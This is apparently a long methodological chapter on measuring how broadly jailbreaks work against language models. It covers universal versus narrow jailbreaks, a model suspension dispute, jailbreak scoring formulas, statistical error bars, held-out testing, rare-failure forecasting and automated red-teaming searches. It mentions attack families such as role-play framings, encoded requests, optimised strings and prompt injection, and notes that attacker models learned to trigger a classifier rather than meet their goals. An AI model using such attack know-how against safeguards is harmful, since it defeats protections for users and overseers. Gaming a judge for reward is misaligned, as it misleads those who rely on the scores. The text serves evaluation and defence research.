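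Unlike the hours in the institute's comparison, these prices can be compared with each other because the attacker and the threshold stay the same. They apply only to an attacker who uses this program and doesn't learn from its results. FAR.AI notes that for some models, involving an expert increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

### What OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures jailbreak resistance across many attacks at once. For one measure, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of adversarial prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity and reported the share that the model refused. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had not used in training, which tests whether the defence carries over to an unfamiliar attacker.

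For the other measure, the attackers read the model's replies and adjust their approach over several turns. If they get n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Its success rate is therefore one minus the attackers' K-trial success rate, with K equal to n. Both measures test the model without the classifiers that protect it in public use, where defences would be stronger.

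Neither a refusal rate nor a worst-case rate shows whether one jailbreak method works on many requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% could come from one method that always works or from many methods that each work occasionally. Suppose 20 methods were each applied to the same 50 requests, and 85 of the resulting 1,000 prompts succeeded. One method might have worked on all 50 requests, which would make it a universal jailbreak, or each method might have worked on only four or five.

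OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it extended its system-level safeguards to cover universal jailbreaks it had found through intensive automated testing.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the difference between a narrow and a universal jailbreak became part of a dispute over whether a model should stay on the market. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for a small group of partners, Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

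Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government's letter gave no details, but that the company understood the reason for the directive to be a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called this a narrow, non-universal jailbreak and said that such a jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a model. It also said that testers, including the UK institute, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

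This account comes from a company defending its product, and it doesn't show how officials weighed the breadth of the jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that weaker, widely available models could find the same vulnerabilities. That argument concerns how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, not how many requests it works on. A narrow jailbreak could still be dangerous if its one success was an exploit that nobody could have produced otherwise.

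*Redeploying Fable 5* distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The post sets no minimum number of requests for any of these, so its definitions are less exact than the rules of the earlier contests.

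### Scoring breadth by degrees

A pass-or-fail definition treats a method that works on seven requests out of ten the same as a method that works on one. Anthropic has since proposed a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that scores breadth separately, as the Frontier Model Forum's draft does. The sum of the breadth score and three others determines a level from 0 to 4, but reviewers can raise the level of even a narrow jailbreak if a single output is severe enough. A jailbreak that provides no capability gain stays at level 0, however broad it is.

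0din, a company that pays researchers for reports of jailbreaks, uses a formula. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* includes a measure called retargetability,

RT = subjects affected / subjects evaluated,

where the subjects are different kinds of forbidden content, such as illegal drugs and copyrighted text. The full score is

10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD).

BV and BM are the shares of vendors and models affected, and FD is the average quality of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. In 0din's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with a quality of 0.8. It scores 6.95, including 2 points for retargetability (RT). The score would be 7.95 if the jailbreak worked on all three subjects, and 4.95 if it couldn't be adapted to other subjects at all, because RT would then be 0.

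Retargetability is a coarse form of context coverage because it counts each subject once. It measures generality across domains, while Anthropic's contests measured it within a single domain. A method that worked on every question about one weapon and on nothing else would count as universal in a contest but would not be retargetable.

The total score mixes success across subjects with transfer to other models. A jailbreak that affects every vendor and every model with perfect quality, but works on only one subject, scores 7.0, slightly higher than the jailbreak in 0din's example, which works on two. RT and the number of subjects tested are therefore more useful than the total score for judging generality across requests. Success on two of three subjects gives the same RT as success on twenty of thirty, but the larger test is much better evidence.

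### What a perfect score on a short list can establish

Suppose that a tester draws requests independently from a large population, and that a jailbreak works on a share p of that population. The chance that it works on all n requests drawn is pⁿ. A low p would make a perfect score unlikely. The lowest p that still gives a perfect score at least a 5% chance is

0.05^(1/n),

which is the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. For ten successes in ten, the limit is about 74%. For eight in eight, it is about 69%.

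| To show a success rate above ... | Requests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 75% | 11 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |

Even under these ideal conditions, ten successes on ten requests fall just short of showing that a method meets FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters. If "the vast majority" means 90%, a tester would need 29 successes in a row. Meeting the threshold of more than five out of eight is much weaker evidence. A method with a true success rate of 40% would succeed on at least six of eight requests about 5% of the time.

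Anthropic chose the ten questions for the private test rather than drawing them independently, and it chose ones whose answers wouldn't be hazardous to reveal. They may therefore differ from the questions that matter most to an attacker. Participants also knew the questions while developing their methods, which makes a perfect score easier to reach than on unseen questions.

The requests may also be closely related. If ten requests form five pairs, and success on one request in a pair guarantees success on the other, a perfect score contains only five independent results, and the lower limit drops from 74% to 55%.

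Similarity between the questions is a bigger problem for conclusions about other domains. Questions about chemical weapons share vocabulary and subject matter, and the same classifier guards them. A disguise that hides chemical terms might work on all of them and be useless for a request about malware. A jailbreak that fails in a well-protected domain may also still work in a less protected one, as Davies's results for biological misuse illustrate. Testing eighty chemistry questions instead of eight would improve the estimate for chemistry but not for other domains.

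A developer can reply that the test was meant to cover only one domain. Someone planning a chemical attack needs answers about chemistry, and a jailbreak that provides them all is dangerous even if it fails on everything else. Sharma and colleagues define universality within a domain for this reason, and they recommend choosing questions that an attacker would need answered. Limiting the list to one domain is therefore reasonable, provided that the claim names the domain. Readers can interpret "worked on all eight of our chemical-weapons questions", but "universal" on its own could refer to any of the standards above.

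## Estimating failure on prompts not yet tried

To estimate how often a failure will occur on untried prompts, a tester has to name the population of prompts that the estimate covers, such as all the cyber requests that a developer's policy forbids or all the prompts that users will send next month. The tested prompts then serve as a sample from that population. The estimate also needs a margin of error, which depends on the number of prompts tested, how much they differ, and the number of replies.

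In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a common mistake in experiments on language. Suppose an experimenter times fifty people reading twenty nouns and twenty verbs, and finds that they read the nouns faster. A statistical test that allows only for differences between people can show that other people would probably also read these twenty nouns faster, but not that people read nouns faster in general, because these twenty might happen to be easy ones. Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", since the experimenter treats the words as fixed but draws a conclusion about the whole language. A tester makes the same mistake by running a jailbreak hundreds of times on a few requests and calculating the margin of error from the number of trials.

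### Standard errors for failures A and B

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a language-model test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. The standard error is then roughly the typical distance between the measured average and the average over the larger set. Miller warns that pooling repeated answers to the same question gives the wrong standard error, because those answers aren't independent draws.

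Failures A and B from the earlier example show how much this can matter. Each had 40 contexts with ten trials per context, and the hit rates were 15% and 10%. If all 400 trials were independent, the standard error of a hit rate p would be

√(p × (1 − p) / 400),

which is 1.8 percentage points for A and 1.5 for B. To treat the contexts as the units instead, let rᵢ be the hit rate in context i, and r the average of these rates over the m = 40 contexts. The standard error is then

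√(Σ (rᵢ − r)² / (m × (m − 1))).

For A, six contexts have a rate of 100% and 34 have a rate of 0%, so the sum is 6 × 0.85² + 34 × 0.15² = 5.1. For B, no context's rate is far from 10%, and the sum is only 0.28.

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 15% | 10% |
| Standard error, 400 trials as units | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Standard error, 40 contexts as units | 5.7 points | 1.3 points |
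| 95% interval, trials as units | 12% to 18% | 7% to 13% |
| 95% interval, contexts as units | 4% to 26% | 7% to 13% |

A's margin more than triples because the first trial in each context already determines the other nine. A tester who had stopped after one trial per context would have had the same 15% and the same uncertainty, so A's 400 trials are worth about 40. In general, if ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same context, m contexts with n trials each are worth about

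m × n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent trials. For A, ρ is 1 and the result is 40. At a correlation of 0.5 it would be 73. For B, ρ is about zero and all 400 trials count. B's standard error even falls slightly when contexts are the units, because its hits happen to be spread a little more evenly than chance would usually spread them. That is probably luck, and a cautious tester would report the 1.5.

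Miller recommends a formula that covers all these cases, the clustered standard error. Let dᵢₖ be the result of trial k in context i (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss) minus the overall hit rate, and let N be the total number of trials. Then

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/N²) × Σᵢ Σₖ Σₗ dᵢₖ × dᵢₗ,

where the last two sums run over all pairs of different trials in the same context. In A's contexts, both trials in a pair are always hits or always misses, so every product is positive and the error grows, to 5.6 points. (The difference from 5.7 comes from dividing by 40 instead of 39.) In B's contexts, positive and negative products nearly cancel.

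Real tests show similar gaps. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller analysed results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error on DROP was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 for a mathematics test with the same 250 questions translated into several languages. These methods are decades old, but according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for them, language-model testers had lacked a standard, tested implementation.

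The choice of unit also affects whether a tester can conclude that A is the more frequent failure. With trials as units, the 5-point difference between A and B has a standard error of 2.3 points, and a tester would call it statistically significant. With contexts as units, the standard error is 5.9 points, and the difference could easily be chance. Miller advises comparing two sets of results question by question where possible, which reduces the standard error if the same questions are hard in both. The difference here could still be chance, because the standard error would be 4.4 points even if A and B were perfectly correlated across contexts.

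Testers can use the same reasoning to plan a test. Miller splits the variance of the average into a part from differences between questions and a part from randomness in the answers. More answers per question reduce only the second part. Running 100 trials instead of ten in each of A's contexts would leave its standard error at 5.7 points, whereas running one trial in each of 400 contexts would reduce it to about 1.8. For B, both the original design and the 400-context design give about 1.5. For estimating the one-trial hit rate, a trial in a new context is therefore at least as informative as another trial in an existing one, although writing a new context takes more work than sampling another reply. A tester who wants to know how many prompts fail at least once in ten trials still needs the repeated trials.

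Contexts can also come in groups. Suppose the 40 contexts belong to eight families of framings, with five contexts in each, and A's six contexts are the five role-plays and one fictional story. If the tester wants to generalise to new families, the families are the units, and A's standard error rises to about 12 points. Eight units are too few for even that figure to be reliable.

Published attack datasets can contain very few distinct requests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, used a released set of prompts that attach optimised strings to a request. The strings differed but the request was always the same, so the set counted as a single context for measuring generalisation across requests. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests.

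### Random splits and held-out families

A standard error is reliable only if the tested contexts are a fair sample. Held-out testing checks an estimate more directly. The tester sets some contexts aside, uses the rest to predict the results in those contexts, and compares the prediction with the actual results.

How good the prediction looks depends heavily on how the tester chooses those contexts. Suppose the tester sets aside eight of A's 40 contexts at random, ignoring which of the eight families they come from. The hit rate will average 15% in both groups, and the role-plays will usually be on both sides of the split, so the prediction will look fairly good. If the tester instead leaves out all the role-plays, the other 35 contexts give a prediction of 3%, but the role-plays' actual hit rate is 100%. Leaving out any of the six families without a hit gives a prediction of 17%, when the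 actual rate is zero. The random split tests predictions for new prompts from familiar families, while leaving out a family tests predictions for an unfamiliar one.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, compared the two kinds of split on real jailbreaks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and report 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. For each of five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained probes (small classifiers) to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the model's internal activations on the prompt alone. Half the examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

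When the researchers split the attempts at random, so that every attack method appeared in both the training and test data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. A Mistral model without safety training was the exception, with consistently higher accuracy on unseen methods.

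Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of prompts. If so, a model's responses to 34 methods may be of little use in predicting its response to a 35th. But the probes may instead have learned a shortcut. On one of the Llama models, the typical method succeeded on 4% of requests and the best on 40%, so a probe could score well on a random split just by recognising the method. This shortcut wouldn't work on a new method, even if the methods shared a weakness. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about the limits of a random split than about the causes of jailbreaks.

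Larger datasets show a similar drop. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, trained classifiers to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Fomin scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.996 on random splits and 0.912 when Fomin left out one dataset at a time. For classifiers built on three other models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points.

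Fomin also left out whole categories of prompts, with every dataset in them. The AUC fell by another 2.8 points, but accuracy fell very unevenly:

| Category | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Instructions hidden in emails, documents or tool output | 62.3% | 61.6% |
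| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The two datasets of direct harmful requests resemble each other, so when only one was left out, the classifier could still learn from similar prompts in the other. The two jailbreak datasets contain quite different attacks, so the second had helped little and removing it as well barely affected the results. A group of prompts therefore counts as a family for this purpose only if results on some members predict results on the others, which a shared label such as "jailbreak" doesn't guarantee. This again depends on how finely the prompts are grouped.

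Random splits were probably easier here because prompts from one dataset share a style. Another classifier could identify a prompt's source 96.6% of the time, and for the 11 datasets that were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, recognising the source was enough to label the prompt correctly. Fomin doesn't claim that this explains the whole drop, since removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points.

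The relevant groups may also be tasks. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), a detector that used only metadata about an AI agent's actions had an AUC of 0.898 on a random split, but 0.640 when the test set contained only new tasks. Different tasks use different tools, so the detector could recognise the task instead of the attack. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes also holding out the harmless activity from the same machines as the held-out attacks, because a detector could otherwise benefit from familiarity with those machines.

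Leaving a family of attacks out of training doesn't always weaken a defence. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) tested a defence trained on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks among its harmful examples. The defence rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% after training on plain requests and two families of jailbreaks. One possible reason is that many jailbreaks leave the harmful request visible, so a defence that recognises the request can ignore the framing. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a detector that caught 99.98% of attacks on average when each of four attack families was missing from its training data. All four try to extract a model's hidden instructions, so they may have enough in common for one detector to catch them all. In both cases the researchers tested their own defence on attacks that nobody had adapted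 to it. Still, the results show that researchers should measure the distance between families rather than assume it.

A second attack family can also change which defence looks best. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards on 100 harmful behaviours with two attacks, one that evolved its prompts by genetic search and one that had a language model write them. The genetic search beat a guard in 3% of attempts and a prompt that encourages refusal in 75%. The language model's prompts beat the guard in about 19% of attempts and the refusal prompt in 7%. The genetic search evaluated a median of 720 candidate prompts per behaviour, compared with 24 for the other attack. The larger number of candidates could explain why it did better against the refusal prompt, but not why it did worse against the guard. A tester who had tried only the genetic search would have greatly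 overestimated how well the guard works in general.

### The chance that the next success has a new framing

Leaving out known families shows how far an estimate can miss on a new one, but not how often new ones will turn up. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed an estimate for this kind of problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose a tester has collected N successful prompts, and f₁ of the framings among them have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will have a framing not yet seen is

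f₁ / N.

With 200 successes and 14 framings seen once, this is 14/200, or 7%.

The reasoning is a form of held-out testing that sets aside one success at a time. Suppose a success chosen at random from the 200 had come last. Its framing would have been new only if none of the other 199 successes shared it, which is true of 14 of the 200. If the next success is like the last one, it also has about a 7% chance of bringing a new framing. This argument assumes nothing about how common the different framings are. However, the count of 14 is partly luck, so the 7% is uncertain by roughly 2 percentage points or more.

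Kneser-Ney uses the number of contexts for one failure mode to predict where it will occur next, while Good-Turing uses the number of framings seen once to predict how often something new will appear. The 7% doesn't show how many framings are missing. There could be one fairly common framing that the tester missed by chance, or hundreds of rare ones.

The estimate also assumes that the next attempt succeeds. If the 200 successes came from 4,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt both succeeds and has a new framing is 14/4,000, or 0.35%. The estimate also depends on how finely prompts are distinguished. In the earlier set of 200 prompts, every framing occurred at least ten times, so the estimated chance of a new framing is zero. The estimated chance of a new text is 100%, because no two of those prompts had exactly the same text.

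Good-Turing estimation assumes that successes are independent random draws from the same source. Repeated trials in the same context violate this assumption. Failure A has 60 hits in six contexts, ten in each. No context has exactly one hit, so the formula gives zero, even though the best estimate of the chance that A will occur in a new context is still 15%. The formula gives zero because the tester ran ten trials in every context. Copying has the same effect in user reports. If everyone who hears about a new jailbreak tries it and reports it, few framings will have only one report, and the estimate will be too low.

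In 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied the method to fuzzing, a form of software testing, by treating each generated input as an animal caught in a survey and each behaviour of the program as a species. The number of behaviours seen only once, divided by the number of inputs, estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour. If every undiscovered bug would show up as a new behaviour, this is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one, which helps testers decide when to stop. The random-draw assumption is most plausible for a fuzzer that generates every input in the same way. The assumption fails for a fuzzer that builds on its earlier finds, and for people searching for jailbreaks, who do the same.

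### Forecasting rare failures at deployment scale

Good-Turing estimation relies on counting successes. A developer may have none after testing a thousand prompts and still need to know what will happen when users send a hundred million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a method for this situation that uses each prompt's probability p of producing the failure in one trial, which can be informative even when it is tiny.

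The method extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth riskiest has a p of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest has a p of 10⁻⁴. Roughly one prompt in 100 is then at least as risky as the first of these, and one in 1,000 at least as risky as the second. As the prompts became ten times rarer, the exponent halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the forecast is as follows:

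| How rare the prompt is | Chance of failure in one trial |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% (forecast) |

A developer who expects 100,000 such prompts should therefore expect the worst one to fail about one time in ten, although no prompt in the test failed nearly that often.

In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score,

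ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test,

ln(1/n) = a × ψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ. They then read off the score for a larger n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line under fairly general conditions, but doesn't guarantee one.

We can also use the same forecast to estimate how many prompts will fail more than half the time, and the chance of at least one failure when users send every prompt once. Small chances add up over many prompts as they do over repeated trials of one prompt, so harm can be likely overall even when no individual prompt is very dangerous.

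Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. A language model wrote large numbers of prompts asking for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of those from 900 prompts to 90,000.

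The remaining forecasts could be very wrong. The average error over all combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

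Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which a program can compute without sampling any replies. An answer can be harmful in many wordings, so the researchers also ran a smaller test in which they sampled at least 100 replies per prompt. In that test, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. The forecasts also worked well for undesired behaviour without an attacker, with 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 in the cases where forecasts matter most, when no system prompt in the test had made the model prefer the bad option.

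The sampling requires many replies, since 100 are too few to distinguish a chance of one in ten thousand from zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses this problem by steering a model towards harmful replies so they occur often enough to measure, then working back to their normal frequency. This estimates the chance of harm for one known prompt, but generalising to unseen prompts still requires something like the method of Jones and colleagues.

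Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tested that method on real user prompts to chatbots that a dataset had marked as toxic, and it did worse. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven open models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

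Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three parts. The first is noise, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high with the settings that Jones and colleagues used. The second is curvature, which can make the forecast too high or too low if the riskiest prompts don't follow a straight line. The third arises when the test is missing a rare kind of prompt that users send. The line then describes only the common kinds, and the forecast can be far too low.

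They demonstrated the third problem with a game in which a small model has to keep a password secret. Most of the prompts came from four families of jailbreak templates, but 0.32% contained optimised strings, which were much more effective. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. The forecast can therefore be wrong even though both sets are random draws from the same population. When they deliberately drew the test prompts from only the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the others, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

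The forecast therefore has the same weakness as a random split, because it extends a pattern found among prompts like those already tested. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study differences between test and deployment prompts, and suggest drawing test prompts from past user prompts or a small public trial to keep the two similar. Their largest extrapolation spanned about three orders of magnitude, while a forecast from a thousand prompts to a billion spans six.

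Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model until its worst failures follow the forecast line. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password game, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The training used samples of the rare prompts, so it doesn't help with kinds of prompts nobody has thought of. They also warn that a model trained to lower its risk score might fail in ways the score doesn't measure, such as revealing the password later in the reply. They found no such leaks in 8,064 longer replies from each trained model. They haven't tried the training on models with more than 8 billion parameters.

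## What adversarial search does to the count

Standard errors and forecasts assume that testers picked their prompts without knowing which would fail. Automated red teaming, a common way of finding jailbreaks, violates this assumption because a program picks prompts based on their results. It proposes prompts, sends them to the model, scores the replies, keeps the prompts that worked best and bases new ones on them. This finds failures efficiently but distorts hit rates and context counts.

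### Returning to successes and stopping early

Suppose a search can use ten framings. One succeeds in 30% of trials, and each of the other nine succeeds in 10%. With 100 trials per framing, a tester would expect 120 hits, and all ten framings would almost certainly have at least one, giving a context count of ten. A search that quickly finds the best framing might give it 900 of the 1,000 trials and divide the remaining 100 among the rest. It would get about 280 hits, but with only about 11 trials each, about three of the nine weaker framings would have none. The number of hits more than doubles and the context count falls to about seven, although the model is the same.

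Many searches also move on from a request as soon as one attempt succeeds. This doesn't affect the context count, but it raises the average hit rate per request. If every attempt has a 10% chance of success and the search continues until one succeeds, a request takes ten attempts on average, but many take fewer. Each request's hit rate is one divided by its number of attempts, and these rates average about 26%.

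Pooling all the attempts avoids this error if the requests are equally hard, but biases the estimate if difficulty varies. Suppose half of the requests always succeed, the other half never do, and the search stops at the first success or after ten attempts. Each easy request then uses one attempt and each hard one uses ten, so the pooled rate is 1/11, or 9%, even though a random request has a 50% chance of success. Stopping at the first success also makes Good-Turing estimation useless across requests, since every successful request has exactly one hit. A tester can recover the missing information by running a fixed number of new trials on every request after the search ends.

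### The best of 36 settings

Suppose an attack has 36 settings, each of which truly succeeds on 20% of requests, and a tester tries each setting on 100 independently drawn requests. The standard error of each score is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 4 percentage points.

The highest of 36 such scores is on average about 2.1 standard errors above the true rate, or between 28% and 29%. A paper that reports only this score overstates the success rate by more than 40%, even if every one of the 3,600 trials was sound. The size of the error depends on the number of settings and the number of requests:

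| Settings tried | Average highest score, 100 requests each | Average highest score, 1,000 requests each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 23% | 21% |
| 10 | 26% | 22% |
| 36 | 28% to 29% | 23% |

Variant sensitivity has the same problem. It would be about 0.3 for the 36 settings with 100 requests each, even though all the settings are equally good.

The tester can correct for this by retesting the chosen setting on requests that played no part in choosing it. In this example, the setting would score 20% on average in the retest, which would add only 100 trials to the original 3,600. The new requests have to be new contexts, because rewordings of the old ones would preserve some of the luck. The tester also has to settle on one setting before the retest, because retesting the top five and reporting the best score would give almost 25% on average.

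Testers often run every setting on the same requests, which can reduce the problem. If a fifth of the requests succeeded under every setting and the rest under none, all 36 settings would have the same score, and choosing the highest would not inflate the result. That score could still be too high or too low, depending on which requests the tester drew.

Maple and colleagues used the same 100 requests to choose the best of their 36 bijection settings and to report its score. Luck can't explain the 81% on Mistral-7B, because if all 36 settings had a true rate of 16%, the best score would average about 24%. Luck could explain part of the best score on Qwen3-0.6B. The six settings that left the request uncoded scored between 33% and 52% on that model, with a mean of 39.5%. If all six were equally good, the highest score would average about 46%. The setting that scored 52% may be better than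 the others, but it would probably score somewhat lower on fresh requests.

### A grid with one prompt per cell

One way to stop a search from returning to the same success is to fix the contexts in advance and look for a prompt in each. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten risk categories, such as criminal planning, and ten attack styles, such as role-play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. At each step, the program takes a prompt from the grid and picks another cell, favouring cells whose prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, and a judge compares the target model's replies to the rewritten prompt and the prompt already there. The prompt that drew the more harmful reply stays in the cell.

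After 2,000 search steps, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, and 98% succeeded against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All of these models are now old. The 92% is close to a context coverage, since about 92 of the 100 cells had a working prompt. It isn't the chance that a typical prompt succeeds, because the search averaged 20 steps per cell and kept only the best prompt in each.

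The program labels each prompt with its target cell and doesn't check whether the prompt belongs there. One of the two evaluators, a classifier called Llama Guard, checked that the reply violated the intended risk category. Neither evaluator checked the attack style, so the number of distinct styles that worked is less certain than the number of risk categories.

In a separate test, Samvelyan and colleagues counted both the successful prompts and the behaviours they covered. They generated 1,000 prompts for 100 specified harmful behaviours and let the model reply four times to each. With Llama Guard as the judge, 66 prompts succeeded, covering 41 behaviours. PAIR, which used the same language model to write 2,000 prompts, had 14 successes covering 11 behaviours. The grid search therefore found more successes, spread across many behaviours. With the benchmark's own judge, however, it had only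 8 successes covering 7 behaviours, and PAIR had 1.

The program needed a filter as well as the cells to keep the prompts different. The filter discards a rewritten prompt that shares too much wording with the prompt it came from, and it removed about 24% of rewrites. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned it off, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the search reused the same effective prompts in many cells. Self-BLEU, a 0-to-1 measure of how many runs of words the prompts share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

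How to interpret this reuse depends on what the tester wants to measure. Someone counting distinct weaknesses should treat the near-copies as one. But if nearly the same wording works in ten risk categories, it may be a universal jailbreak, and the number of categories is then a useful measure of its breadth. Samvelyan and colleagues also note that reuse helps reveal failures that don't depend on the category.

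They then trained Llama 2 7B to refuse prompts from 12 runs of the search. On 300 prompts from three other runs, the success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the final grid succeeded. The 300 held-out prompts had been found by searching against the old model, so they tested protection against attacks like those used in training, while the new search could find attacks that still worked.

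### Rewarding attacks for being different

A grid requires someone to choose the categories. An alternative is to train the attacking model to vary its attempts. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the attacker a specific goal each time, such as getting instructions for a particular crime, and let it make several attempts, rewarding it more for attempts unlike the previous ones.

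The diversity score was based on the cosine similarity of the attacks' embeddings, with less similar attacks scoring higher. A separate style score measured how differently the attacks asked, apart from their goals. It was computed by finding the directions in which the goals' embeddings vary, removing those directions from every attack's embedding, and comparing what was left.

The table shows their results on GPT-4 Turbo, with 654 test goals and ten attacks per goal. OpenAI's moderation classifier judged success.

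| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, not trained | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Also penalised for resembling earlier batches | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Trained with specific goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Also rewarded for overall difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Rewarded for difference in style instead | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

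The attacker trained only for success produced almost the same attack every time, an extreme case of a search returning to what worked. When only the best of the ten attacks for each goal is counted, both this attacker and those rewarded for difference succeeded on 100% of the goals. Coverage of the goals therefore couldn't distinguish a repeated trick from a varied set of attacks.

Counting the 654 goals as contexts would greatly overstate how many kinds of harmful help the model gave, because the moderation classifier counted any sufficiently unsafe reply as a success, whatever the goal. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply achieved the assigned goal, the success rate was 15% for the attacker trained with specific goals and 3% for the two that were also rewarded for diversity. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the classifier rather than pursue their assigned goals.

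The method did better on prompt injections, where achieving the assigned goal was the only measure of success. The attacker rewarded for style succeeded in 35% of attempts across 1,102 test goals and had a style diversity of 0.62. The untrained attacker had a higher style diversity, 0.78, but succeeded in only 2% of attempts. Results varied considerably between training runs in both experiments.

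Later work has changed both approaches. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every sufficiently effective prompt in a cell instead of only one. This gives a tester some idea of how many different prompts work in each cell, but a larger collection doesn't mean that more cells have a working prompt. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards for differing from past prompts increase diversity at first but become less effective as training continues.

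### Trivial variants

A program rewarded for finding new contexts may learn to satisfy the definition of "new" with trivial changes. Beutel and colleagues found that their attacker could raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text to a prompt, so they penalised length. Their comparison attacker, penalised for resembling earlier batches, scored four times as high on diversity as the one trained only for success, but its attacks still looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

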